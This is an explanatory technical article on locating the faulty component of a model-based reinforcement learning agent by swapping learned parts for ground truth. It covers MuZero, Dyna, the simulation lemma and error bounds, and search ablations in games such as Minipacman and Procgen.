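# Finding Which Part of a Model-Based Agent Fails: Replacing Learned Components with Ground Truth

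## The parts of a model-based agent and the logic of replacing one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. A model-based agent also learns a model of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the likely result of an action without taking it. Because such an agent has several learned parts, researchers can't tell from its score alone which part is at fault when it does badly in a situation unlike those it trained on. One way to find out is to replace a single part with the truth and measure how much the score improves. For example, the agent can plan with the real game instead of its learned model of the game. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on game-playing programs, simulated robots and agents built on language models.

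### A maze agent and its five parts

Minipacman, a toy version of the arcade game Ms. Pacman, makes a convenient example. The player moves through a maze of 15 by 19 squares, eating food and avoiding ghosts. The state is everything that bears on what happens next: the walls, the remaining food, and the positions of the player and the ghosts. At each step the agent takes one of five actions, the state changes, and the game pays a reward, which is a number such as one point for a piece of food. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

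G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.97, a point that arrives ten steps after the next reward adds about 0.74 to the return.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this game, with that discount factor, to study how agents perform in unfamiliar mazes. They trained agents on a fixed set of 5, 10 or 100 randomly generated mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on the game's standard maze, which a person designed and none of the agents had seen.

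An agent of this kind has five parts, four of them learned. The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, such as where the player and the ghosts will be if the player turns left. The reward predictor predicts the reward for that step. The value function estimates the total future reward from a state, so the agent can stop looking ahead at some point and still account for later rewards. The policy prior is a distribution over actions that the agent computes before any lookahead, as a first guess at what to do. The fifth part, the planner, is an ordinary search or update algorithm that queries the other four and combines their outputs.

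Agents can plan in two ways. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to choose its next action. In background planning, it uses the model to produce data or targets for training its policy or value function, which improves later decisions. Many agents do both, but agents that do only one are easier to analyze.

### One decision of a MuZero-style agent

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model both when it acts and when it prepares its training targets. It plans with Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. In the maze, MuZero makes a decision as follows.

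A network turns the recent screens into a hidden state, a list of numbers that stands for the present situation. From it the policy prior gives a probability for each action and the value function gives an estimate of the return. The search then runs a fixed number of simulations, ten per move in the Minipacman experiments. In each simulation the planner walks down the tree from the present situation, at every point taking the action with the highest score

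Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, P(a) is its policy prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total over all actions, and c is about 1.25 when the counts are small. On reaching an action that it has not tried before, the planner calls the transition model and the reward predictor for the next hidden state and the reward, and calls the value function on that new state. It adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at the end, with the usual discounting, and uses the sum to update Q and N for every step of the path. After the last simulation the agent samples its real action, favouring those that the search tried most often.

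The policy prior can keep the search from ever examining an action. Suppose it gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.1, and nine simulations have all gone left with an average result of 0.5. Left now scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/10, or 0.76, and right scores 1.25 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.38. The tenth simulation also goes left, and the search ends without ever querying the transition model about the corridor on the right. (MuZero adds a little random noise to the prior at the root of the tree, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.) If the food was on the right, the agent has planned and still made a bad move, though its transition model may have been perfectly accurate about both corridors.

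In MuZero, a single network function outputs both the next hidden state and the reward, so replacing it with the real game usually replaces two of the five parts at once. The hidden state also need not resemble the real game state, which makes it harder to say what its true counterpart would be.

### One training update of a Dyna-style agent

Dyna is much older. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a loop in which the agent alternates between real experience and experience that it draws from a learned world model, and applies the same learning rule to both. In the version that he named Dyna-Q, the agent stores a number Q for every pair of state and action. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the planning part in three steps: pick a state and an action at random, obtain a reward and a next state from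 the model, and apply the update

Q ← Q + β(r + γe − Q),

where β is a step size and e is the highest Q in the next state.

Suppose the player has a wall on its right, but the transition model has wrongly learned that the way is open and leads to food. The stored Q for "right" is 3.0, the highest of any action in that state. The model returns a reward of 1 and a next state worth 4.0, so with γ = 0.97 the target is 1 + 0.97 × 4.0 = 4.88, and a step size of 0.1 raises Q to 3.19. In the real maze, the player would have stayed in place and earned nothing, so the target would have been 0.97 × 3.0 = 2.91 and Q would have fallen to 2.99. The model's mistake is now in the value function, which also serves as the policy here because the agent takes the action with the highest Q. The planner in a Dyna-style agent is the choice of which imagined steps to run and how many. Sutton tried 0, 10 and 100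 of them per real step in a small maze with a single goal, using a related version that stores its policy separately. With 100, the agent generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. More recent Dyna-style agents keep the loop but replace the tables with neural networks.

The Dyna agent does not use a model when it acts. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton calls execution "fully reactive" because no planning comes between perception and action.

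### Why a low score does not name the faulty part

States, levels, tasks or action sequences are off-distribution when the training data covered them thinly or not at all, and this takes a different form for each part of the agent. The transition model is off-distribution when the agent tries an action in a place where it has little experience, or when the planner unrolls the model for more steps than were used in training (MuZero trains on five). The reward predictor is off-distribution when the agent encounters a source of reward or penalty that was rare or absent in training. Generalising to a new maze is harder for the value function than for either of these, because the value of a square depends on the layout of the whole maze, while the effect of stepping left depends mostly on what is next to the player. The policy prior can fail by giving almost no probability to the one action that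 the new maze requires. The planner has no training data of its own, but its settings were tuned on particular mazes, and ten simulations may be too few in others.

So a new maze can be out of distribution for the value function but in distribution for the transition model. Any of the five faults can still lead to the same failure, where the player walks into a dead end and loses to a ghost.

In one of Sutton's early experiments, three Dyna systems learned a short path to a goal. After 1,000 steps, he blocked that path and opened a longer one, which left all three with an outdated world model. The system with a separately stored policy earned almost nothing over the next 2,000 steps, while the two Dyna-Q systems reliably found the new path after about 800. An outdated model was therefore not enough, by itself, to keep an agent stuck. The comparison does not show that the policy was at fault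 either, because the systems differed both in how they stored their policies and in how they picked imagined actions.

### The method and where it came from

Engineers face the same problem with any system that passes data through a chain of components. In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) studied programs that find people in photographs. These programs then worked in four stages: extract features from the image, detect body parts, score the spatial arrangement of the parts, and use context to discard duplicate detections. Parikh and Zitnick hired people online to do individual stages and built complete detectors that combined human and machine components. On the harder of their two image sets, human part detection raised average precision, a score from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.24, from about 0.46 for the all-machine detector. Human judgement of spatial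 arrangement made no consistent difference. They concluded that part detection was the weakest link, but warned that their analysis did not account for dependencies between the stages.

Parikh and Zitnick's companion paper, *Human-Debugging of Machines*, sets out the general procedure and suggests speech recognition and machine translation as further uses. It requires that the substitute receive the same information as the component it replaces. A person who sees the whole photograph, for example, does a different job from a program that sees one small patch. The same condition applies to games, where a simulator may hold facts that never appear on the agent's screen.

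Two things change when the system is an agent. The experimenter often has an exact substitute, since the game itself gives true transitions and rewards, whereas hired workers get distracted and make mistakes. On the other hand, a person detector handles each photograph once, while an agent's action determines the next state it meets, so one replacement can alter everything that the other parts receive afterwards. For agents the recipe runs like this:

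1. Take a trained agent that fails and freeze all its learned parts.
2. Fix the test distribution, such as a set of new mazes, along with the search budget and every other setting.
3. Choose a reference agent that shows what a good score on that test would be.
4. Pick one part and replace it with its true counterpart, giving the substitute the same inputs. This is an oracle substitution.
5. Rerun the test and compare the new return with that of the failing agent and that of the reference agent.

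The comparison is easiest to read as a share, the recovered gap:

recovered gap = (return after substitution − return of failing agent) / (return of reference agent − return of failing agent)

Suppose that an agent trained on ten mazes scores 200 points on the standard Minipacman maze, and 260 when its planner uses the real game in place of the learned model. (Both figures are invented.) Hamrick and colleagues report a median of about 499 for agents trained and tested on the standard maze. With those agents as the reference, the recovered gap is (260 − 200) / (499 − 200), or 20 per cent. If the reference were instead the agents trained and tested on the generated mazes, whose median was about 320, the recovered gap would be 50 per cent. A recovered gap therefore means little unless its author names the reference agent. Here 499 is the better choice because it comes from the maze on which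 the failing agent was tested.

The share is negative if replacing a part with ground truth makes the agent worse, and it exceeds 100 per cent if the agent with the true part beats the reference. The shares for different parts don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because the parts interact.

Random variation between training runs limits how small an effect the measure can detect. In the Atari game Hero, ten training runs of the same MuZero agent gave final scores from about 16,100 to 37,200, with a median of 29,900, so a 3,000-point gain from a substitution in one such agent could be due to chance. In Minipacman, the reference agents scored between 494 and 504 on the standard maze, so a gain of 60 points would be much larger than the variation between runs.

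### Four operations, at two moments

Experimenters can intervene on a part in four ways, and the results mean different things. Replacing the part with ground truth measures how much its errors hurt the agent's performance. A game provides the true transitions and rewards, but experimenters have to compute the true values or estimate them by continuing play from each state.

Removing a part measures how much it contributes but doesn't reveal its errors. For example, removing a value function may halve an agent's return even though the function is badly wrong in new mazes.

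A part can also be replaced with a retrained version, for instance a reward predictor fitted to data from the test mazes while everything else stays frozen. If retraining recovers about as much performance as ground truth does, the part probably lacked only data. If ground truth helps but retraining does not, the problem may lie in the part's design or training objective.

Replacing the planner keeps the learned parts the same but changes which ones the agent relies on. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with a breadth-first search that tries all actions in turn, ignores the policy prior and picks the action with the highest estimated value. If return drops after this change, the cause may be errors in the value function that the policy prior had kept out of the search.

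Each operation can happen at test time only, in an agent that has finished learning, or be in force throughout training.

| Operation | At test time only | Throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the truth | The trained agent searches with the real game | The agent searches with the true rules from its first game on |
| Remove the part | The agent acts on its policy prior, without search | The agent learns from one-step lookahead, without deep search |
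| Retrain the part | One part learns from new data while the rest stays frozen | The other parts learn alongside the improved one |
| Change the planner | Breadth-first search takes over from tree search | A limit on search depth applies while the agent learns |

The timing of the swap matters because a MuZero-style agent learns from its own search. Its policy prior trains towards the search's visit counts, and its value function trains towards observed rewards plus a value that the search computed. Using the true model during training therefore changes both sets of targets, as well as the games the agent plays and learns from. If the return rises, the researcher cannot attribute the gain to better predictions when the agent chooses actions. A swap made only at test time leaves the value function and policy prior unchanged, so it is better for explaining why a particular trained agent fails.

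Comparing separately trained agents can change more than one component at once, as with MuZero and its predecessor AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches with the actual rules of the game, both in training and in play. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, which searches with a learned model, slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go. This is good evidence that a learned model can be sufficient for Go, but it is not an oracle substitution, because each program trained its own value function and policy, and MuZero's networks had 16 residual blocks (the repeated units of the network) to AlphaZero's 20.

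To find errors in a pure Dyna-style agent's transition model, the experimenter has to replace the model with the real environment during training. The agent does not use the model when it acts, so replacing it at test time leaves the return unchanged, however bad the model is. By then, the errors have already affected the value function and the policy.

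## How transition, reward and value errors combine in a plan's score

A mistake in the transition model, the reward predictor or the value function can make the planner's score for an action sequence too high or too low. We can use the formula for the score to divide the total error exactly among the three components, but there is more than one way to divide it.

### Two ways to split the same error

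Let the agent be in state s₀ and consider a sequence of H actions. The planner's score is

Σ γᵗ r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) + γᴴ v̂(ŝ_H),

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. The true score is

Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) + γᴴ v(s_H).

A hat marks anything learned or imagined. The transition model predicts state ŝₜ after t steps, and the real game would reach state sₜ from the same starting state. The functions r and v are the true reward and value, and r̂ and v̂ are the agent's versions.

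To separate the errors, add and subtract the true reward of the imagined state. Each reward term in the difference then becomes

r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) = [r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(ŝₜ, aₜ)] + [r(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ)].

The left bracket is the reward predictor's mistake about an imagined state. In the right bracket both terms use the true reward and only the state differs, so the transition model is responsible for it. The same step works for the value at the end, and collecting terms gives a split at imagined states:

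- reward error = Σ γᵗ [r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(ŝₜ, aₜ)]
- value error = γᴴ [v̂(ŝ_H) − v(ŝ_H)]
- transition error = Σ γᵗ [r(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ)] + γᴴ [v(ŝ_H) − v(s_H)]

One could equally well add and subtract the learned reward of the true state. That gives a split at true states:

- reward error = Σ γᵗ [r̂(sₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ)]
- value error = γᴴ [v̂(s_H) − v(s_H)]
- transition error = Σ γᵗ [r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r̂(sₜ, aₜ)] + γᴴ [v̂(ŝ_H) − v̂(s_H)]

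Both splits are exact, and both add up to the planner's score minus the true score.

Suppose the Minipacman planner scores the sequence left, up, up, with γ set to 1 to keep the sums simple. A wall blocks the move left, so in the real maze the player stays in place and then moves up a passage with no food. The transition model wrongly predicts that the player moves left into the next corridor, where there is food. The figures below are invented.

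| | True functions, true path | Learned functions, true path | True functions, imagined path | Learned functions, imagined path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, step 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward, step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value at the end | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Score | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

The planner's score is 12 and the true score is 4, so the error is 8 points. The two splits divide it as follows.

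| | Reward error | Value error | Transition error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At imagined states | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| At true states | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The transition model causes half of the error on one account and seven eighths of it on the other. The 3 points in dispute are the extra mistakes that the reward predictor and the value function make in the imagined corridor. Those mistakes need two faults at once: the transition model has to send the player to the wrong place, and the other functions have to misjudge that place. Repairing either fault removes them. (Measuring the reward error at true states and the value error at imagined ones, or the reverse, is also legitimate, and gives the transition model 5 or 6 points.)

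The columns of the larger table correspond to possible experiments. Planning with the real game in place of the transition model lowers the score from 12 to 5, removing 7 points of error. Keeping the transition model but supplying the true reward and value lowers it from 12 to 8, removing 4. The two reductions add up to 11 points, although the total error is only 8. A later section covers the same effect in measured returns.

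The transition error can be divided further, by step. The proof of one lemma in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) defines a series of mixed returns, in which the real dynamics run for the first j steps and the learned model runs from there on. Neighbouring returns differ only in whether the real dynamics or the model produces one particular step, so each difference isolates one model error, made at a state that the real system reaches. The differences add up to the whole gap between the real and the imagined return.

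### The simulation lemma

An exact split requires the true functions at every state on both paths. Theorists usually assume only a bound on the error in each part of the model, and derive from these a bound on the error in the predicted return.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the classic result, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for problems with a finite number of states. If every expected reward and transition probability in a model is within α of its true value, and α is small enough, the model's estimate of the discounted return is within ε of the truth for every policy and starting state. An α of the order of (ε/(N·T·G))² is small enough, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps before discounting makes later rewards negligible, and G is the largest return possible in T steps. Kearns and Singh used the lemma to work out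 how often an exploring agent must visit a state before it can rely on its statistics there. Because the same α bounds both reward and transition errors, this version doesn't show which of them matters more.

Later versions have separate terms. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form for rewards between 0 and 1:

error in return ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

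Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward and ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. Both kinds of error can recur at every step, which gives each a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Each transition error can also affect the whole remaining return, which can itself be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the factor for transition errors is squared.

With γ = 0.97 and both errors equal to 0.1, the reward term is 3.3 and the transition term is 53.9. The bound is useless here because no return in such a problem can exceed 33.3. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the standard proof, which adds newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Their corrected bound is 21.9 for the same numbers, and they construct a two-state problem in which the error equals the bound. They also show that if an agent follows the best policy for the wrong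 model, the return it loses is at most twice this bound.

A particular agent may fail because of its reward error even though the lemma gives transition error the larger coefficient. The agent's reward error may be much larger than its transition error, and the worst case that the coefficients describe may never arise. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that "the reward error is not severe compared to the model error", which describes the coefficients fairly but doesn't identify the cause of a particular agent's failure.

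### A bound with separate Lipschitz coefficients

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a version for continuous states that depends on how sensitive the environment is. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be the constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. Let ε_dyn be the largest distance between a predicted and a true next state, over all states and actions, and ε_rew the largest reward error. Their Lemma 1 says that for deterministic dynamics

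gap in return ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))],

provided that γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1.

The proof compares the real and imagined paths step by step. At each step, the existing distance between them grows by a factor of at most L_f(1 + L_π), and the model adds a new error of at most ε_dyn. The resulting difference in reward is at most L_r(1 + L_π) times the distance. The condition ensures discounting shrinks these differences faster than the dynamics enlarge them, so their sum stays finite. The lemma has no value term because the imagined path continues forever instead of stopping after H steps.

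Timor and colleagues ran some of their tests on small control problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. In 30 of these, γ was 0.8, L_f was about 0.28, L_π was almost 0 and L_r was between 0.82 and 1.49. With L_r = 1, the reward coefficient is 1/0.2 = 5 and the transition coefficient is 0.8/(0.2 × 0.776), or about 5.2. The coefficients are almost equal, so the simulation lemma's large penalty on transition error disappears in this setting.

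The transition coefficient can be much larger than the reward coefficient in environments where differences between states persist. If γ is 0.97, L_f is 1 (two players who start one square apart stay one square apart) and L_π is 0, the reward coefficient is 33 and the transition coefficient is about 1,080. Raising L_π to 0.1 takes γL_f(1 + L_π) to 1.07, so the lemma no longer applies. Timor and colleagues leave that case open. The lemma also doesn't cover a policy that switches abruptly from one action to another at some boundary between continuous states, because such a policy has no Lipschitz constant.

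Timor and colleagues measure reward error at imagined states, so their proof uses the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the true reward. They nevertheless present the result as a reason to lower the constants of the learned dynamics and reward, advice that better fits the split that measures reward error at true states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) places the Lipschitz assumption on the learned reward model. It finds that the effect of a one-step transition error can grow with the square of the planning horizon, while reward error accumulates only linearly.

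### Why a worst-case bound is not an attribution

Timor and colleagues compared the real gap with the bound in 525 configurations, each combining an environment, a policy and a deliberately perturbed model. The bound held in all of them. The median ratio of bound to gap was about 65 overall, 29 for the 375 linear-quadratic problems and 286 for the 150 synthetic ones. In a few cases the gap came within 0.1 per cent of the bound, so no smaller bound of the same form would hold everywhere.

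A bound this loose can't show which component caused the gap. If both errors in the worked setting are 0.1, the reward term is 0.5 and the transition term is 0.52, for a total of 1.02. If the real gap is 29 times smaller, about 0.035, either term alone is at least fourteen times the gap, so the whole gap could come from the reward predictor or from the transition model and the bound would be the same. The bound also uses the largest error anywhere, including at states the agent never visits. It adds the absolute sizes of the errors, so a reward error that cancels a transition error is counted as if it had widened the gap.

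Timor and colleagues used the bound to decide how to divide a data budget between transition samples and reward samples. With the Lipschitz constants in the formula, the recommended ratio was too high by a median factor of about 1,970. They then replaced the constants with measured sensitivities. To measure these, they moved the true dynamics slightly towards the learned ones, kept the reward fixed, and recorded the change in return, then did the same for the reward. On 18 separate nonlinear test problems, the new recommended ratio was within about 6 per cent of the best ratio at the median. This measurement resembles a small component swap and requires access to the true functions.

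*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) shows the same contrast in larger environments. Its agents learn inside a model that also predicts a cost, such as units lost in a StarCraft battle. The paper proves that the gap between real and imagined cost splits exactly into a transition error and a cost-prediction error, both measured at the states the real system visits, and derives a bound from this split. For 14 imagined steps, the bound exceeds the largest gap any model could produce once the average transition error passes 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the recorded data were not enough to establish that this error was even below 1. The gap itself could be measured, and the model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third of the real cost in the two examples the paper details. On the battle task, the cost predictor's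 bias at recorded states was under 1 per cent of the real cost, so most of the shortfall had to come from elsewhere. The bias in the predicted next states had the right sign to explain it.

### When a wrong score costs nothing

A score affects the return only through the actions the agent takes because of it. In the maze example, the sequence that begins with left scores 12 but is truly worth 4. Suppose the best sequence that begins with right is truly worth 7. If the planner scores that sequence correctly, the agent goes left and loses 3 points. If the planner overrates it by 8 too, it scores 15, and the agent goes right and loses nothing, even though the planner has made two large errors. The agent also usually carries out only the first action before planning again, so choosing the wrong sequence does no harm if it begins with the same action as the best one.

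Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a study of agents that must choose which of several machine-learning programs to run. When every option's score is within ε of its true value, picking the option with the highest score loses nothing if the best option's true value exceeds the next best by more than 2ε, and at most 2ε otherwise. The bound is 2ε because the errors can lower the best option's score by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε.

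They also construct a model that always picks the worse candidate. Running a candidate produces one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits, and the model must describe all eleven with a single probability. Candidate A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and its other bits are usually 0. Candidate B succeeds 30 per cent of the time and its other bits are usually 1. The best fit to all the data gives A a probability of 0.16 and B 0.85, so the model picks B every time. This fit is poor for the success bit, the only one that determines which candidate is better.

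Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how transition errors affect planning in a small grid world, where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state are relevant to this task, and the other six describe distractions such as a randomly moving object. The planner always used the true reward and an exact table of values, so the transition model was the only source of error. They added noise to the model's predictions and varied which numbers it affected. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only on the distractions reached the goal 97 per cent of the time, as often as a perfect model, while the one with most of its noise on the relevant numbers reached it 37 per cent of the time. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, compared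 with −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers.

The planner rounds positions to whole squares before looking up their value, so success also stayed flat while the noise on the player's position was small, and collapsed once the noise was large enough to put the player in the wrong square. These results come from a world built so that the relevant numbers were known in advance. Wang and colleagues also tried estimating relevance from a learned model, and reported a negative result.

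An error that leaves the choice unchanged is harmless for a single decision by a fixed agent. But a MuZero-style agent also learns from its search, so a score that is 8 points too high can leave the current action unchanged and still distort the values the agent uses later.

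## Removing search: what planning contributes in training and on unseen levels

A MuZero-style agent uses search to make training targets, to choose actions during training and to choose actions at test time. Hamrick and colleagues removed search from one of these uses at a time and found that most of its value comes from its use in training. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a search-free agent on game levels that neither had trained on.

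### Five versions of one agent

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is the maze game, with an unlimited supply of generated mazes. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Go, the agent played on a 9 by 9 board against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level. The other three tasks use simulated bodies. Acrobot must swing a double pendulum upright, Cheetah must run and Humanoid must stand up. The search ran 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

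Each variant of the agent makes learning targets with either the full search or a one-step lookahead, and chooses actions either with the full search or by sampling from the policy prior. The alternatives to full search take less computation.

| Variant | Learning targets | Acting in training | Acting at test time | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7% |
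| Learn | Full search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5% |
| Data | One step | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy prior | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

On this scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the complete MuZero (bottom row) scores 100. The medians cover all eight tasks, with ten training runs per task.

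Search at test time adds 9.7 points, from 90.3 to 100. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the last two variants train the same way and differ only in how they act afterwards. Planning's two roles in training add 21.8 and 20.0 points to the One-Step agent separately. Together they add 43.6, close to the sum, and a statistical test showed no interaction between them.

The One-Step agent's model also learns to predict only one step ahead, while the models in the other variants learn to predict five. Some of the gain from 46.7 may therefore come from training a better model, regardless of how search uses it. The design adds test-time search only to an agent whose policy prior has already learned from search. An agent with a weaker prior might gain more from test-time search, but the design includes no such variant.

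### Tasks that depart from the median

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the medians don't show. The last column below gives the change from Learn+Data to the complete agent, which is the contribution of search at test time.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Added by test-time search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
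| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |

Performance in Acrobot and Go depends heavily on search at test time. Without it, the Go agent's win rate against Pachi falls from 72 to 40 per cent, and the Acrobot score falls from about 620 to 203.

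In Sokoban the Data agent scores nothing. It collects its experience with a full search, but its policy prior does not learn to solve a single puzzle from one-step targets. The reverse happens in Acrobot, where the Learn agent gets good targets but acts from its prior during training and never finds the sparse reward. When Hamrick and colleagues later trained the same variant to reconstruct its observations as well, it did obtain reward, and they concluded that the original variant had learned a poor model.

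The Data variant did best on Hero and Minipacman, beating the complete agent on both. Deeper search during training produced a weaker policy prior in Minipacman (rank correlation between depth and score of −0.88) but a stronger one in Go (0.96). Depth made little difference in most other tasks, and even in Sokoban and Go a tree only two steps deep recovered reasonable performance. The number of simulations during training had a larger effect. Increasing it strengthened the prior on every task up to a point, beyond which performance fell on many tasks.

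### Larger searches at test time

Hamrick and colleagues then froze the trained agents and varied only the number of simulations at test time, up to 625, on all the tasks except Go. The complete agents scored 7.4 points higher than agents that acted without search. This gap is slightly smaller than the 9.7 points reported earlier because the experiment covers fewer tasks and uses scores from the final saved networks instead of an average over the last part of training.

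At 625 simulations, the median score across tasks was 4.7 points lower than with the agents' usual search. As the search grew, scores rose on Acrobot and Sokoban, fell on Minipacman and showed no clear trend on the other tasks. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model compound along the longer imagined paths. A larger search also visits more states where the value function may be wrong, so this experiment alone cannot separate the two possible causes.

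All of these agents were tested on the kind of situation they had trained on. Sokoban puzzles and Minipacman mazes vary from game to game, but each game uses the same generator in training and testing. Search also played a small role in the study's own test on unfamiliar mazes, which belongs with the experiments that give the planner the real game.

### MuZero and a search-free replica on unseen levels

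Procgen is a suite of 16 Atari-style games whose levels are generated by a program, so experimenters can control how many levels an agent trains on. Anand and colleagues trained on 500 levels of each game at the hard setting, for 30 million frames, and tested on levels from the full unlimited set. They scaled each game's scores so that its stated minimum was 0 and its maximum was 1, then averaged across the games.

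Their MuZero ran 50 simulations per move and reran its search on stored experience to refresh the training targets, a version known as MuZero Reanalyse. For comparison, they built a replica with the same code, network architecture and replay strategy that learned by Q-learning. This is the rule that trains the Dyna-Q agent described earlier, but the replica applied it to real experience instead of imagined steps. It took the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional random actions. A second version also learned to predict rewards and values five steps ahead, as MuZero does, but never planned with those predictions.

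The researchers also added one of three extra losses to MuZero, each giving the transition model a training signal that does not depend on reward. The reconstruction loss trains the network to reproduce future screens. The contrastive loss trains it to distinguish the encoding of the true future screen from those of other screens. The self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own encoding of the future screen, without using other screens for comparison.

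| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning replica | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Replica with five-step model, no planning | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| The same, with reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 |

These are medians over three training runs, or five for MuZero with and without reconstruction. Individual runs of plain MuZero ranged from 0.48 to 0.55 on unseen levels.

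Most of the gap between 0.36 and 0.50 on new levels closes without planning. The replica recovers 0.09 of the 0.14 by learning a five-step model that it never uses to plan. Learning to predict several steps ahead seems to improve the internal features that the value estimates depend on. With the reconstruction loss as well, the replica reaches 0.54 without any search, which is above plain MuZero.

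The remaining 0.05 between MuZero and the replica with a five-step model does not measure test-time search either, because the two agents differ in several other ways:

- MuZero trains a policy on the results of its search, and the replica has no policy at all.
- The replica's value targets assume the best-looking action at the end of five real steps. MuZero's use the value network's own estimate there.
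- MuZero explores by sampling from its search results, while the replica explores by choosing random actions now and then.
- At test time MuZero searches and the replica does not.

Any of these could explain the difference, and some could have opposite effects. Running the trained MuZero on the unseen levels with its search switched off would isolate the last one, but Anand and colleagues did not report that test.

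MuZero leads the replica with a five-step model by 0.12 on its training levels and by 0.05 on new ones. Its lead over the plain replica also shrinks, from 0.21 to 0.14. If planning helped mainly by letting the agent adapt to unfamiliar levels, these leads should be larger on new levels. The results fit better with the explanation that MuZero learned its training levels more thoroughly and kept part of that advantage on new ones.

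*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) sets out a stricter design for the same difficulty in AlphaZero, using a module that steers the search towards tactical moves in Gomoku and Go. Training with the module and testing without it measures what the network has stored in its weights, while training without it and testing with it measures what the module contributes during play. Applying this design to search itself would need an agent trained without deep search that searches at test time, a variant that Hamrick and colleagues left out.

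Removing an agent's search procedure may not remove all of its planning, because its network may still do some internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for signs of planning in a recurrent network that acts with no search procedure and was trained without an explicit world model.

### What changed scores on unseen levels more

The number of training levels had a much larger effect on scores on unseen levels than the choice between MuZero and its replica. MuZero scored 0.07 on unseen levels after training on 10 levels, 0.29 after 100, 0.50 after 500, and 0.68 with unlimited levels. Its score on the training levels stayed between 0.71 and 0.73. The planner was the same each time, so search did not make up for a narrow training set.

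The extra losses needed variety too. With 10 levels the best of them reached only 0.13. With 100 levels the three scored between 0.40 and 0.47, well above plain MuZero. (The results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single training run each, so small differences between losses mean little there.)

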